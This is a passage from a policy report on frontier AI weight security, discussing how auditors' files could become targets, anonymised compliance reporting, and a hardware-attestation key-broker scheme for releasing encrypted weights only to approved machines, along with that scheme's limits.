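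The assessor would become a target too. A foreign intelligence service that could not get into a developer at SL4 might get into the assessor's office and find the files of several developers. Anyone who holds such files should therefore have to protect them about as well as the developer protects its weights. Few auditing firms could do that today, which is another reason to use government inspectors or the research centres.

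Some of the risk is easy to remove. Inspectors can read detailed evidence on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. An agency can publish results without helping an attacker, as the DoD Office of Inspector General did in 2019 by calling the companies Contractors A to J. Mitch and colleagues suggested an annual report on common weaknesses that names no developer. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which one a detailed description referred to, so the report would have to stay general.

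Auditors' files on a company's security need careful handling because a thief could steal them. That risk doesn't justify relying on self-attestation instead, since the company would still have to write down much of the same information for its own security team, and a thief could steal that copy.

### Evidence from the hardware

Some evidence of compliance could come from computer chips. With hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement about the machine it is in and the software it is running. A regulator could use these statements to check that a developer decrypts its weights only on approved machines, without trusting the staff who run the machines.

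Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, described one attempt to do this. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released a specification called Weight Custody Manifest for developers that let customers run a model on the customers' own machines. The weights stay encrypted, and a separate service called a key broker holds the key. The exchange has four steps:

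1. The machine that wants to run the model asks the broker for a random challenge that works only once.
2. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the developer requires it, signs a reply. The reply ties the challenge to a fingerprint of the running software and to a key for receiving the secret safely.
3. The broker checks the signatures, whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificates, and whether the reply is recent.
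4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker releases the decryption key in a form that only that software can open.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker support for that claim, because it runs on an ordinary computer with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic evidence. They check only the logic of the protocol and skip the cryptographic checks on AI chips. A regulator would have to repeat the exchange on the machines the developer used.

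Even then, a valid signature does not prove that the chip is secure. If an attacker has physically extracted a chip's signing key, the broker cannot distinguish the attacker's signature from a genuine one. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. A foreign state with access to a data centre might try such an attack.

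Attestation would still be a useful supplement, because it could give a regulator a continuous record between inspections. That would partly answer Davies's complaint about assessments at a single point in time. But the record would cover only machines that requested a key from the broker. Reading the unencrypted backup on the invented company's old server requires no key, so inspectors or penetration testers would still have to find that backup.
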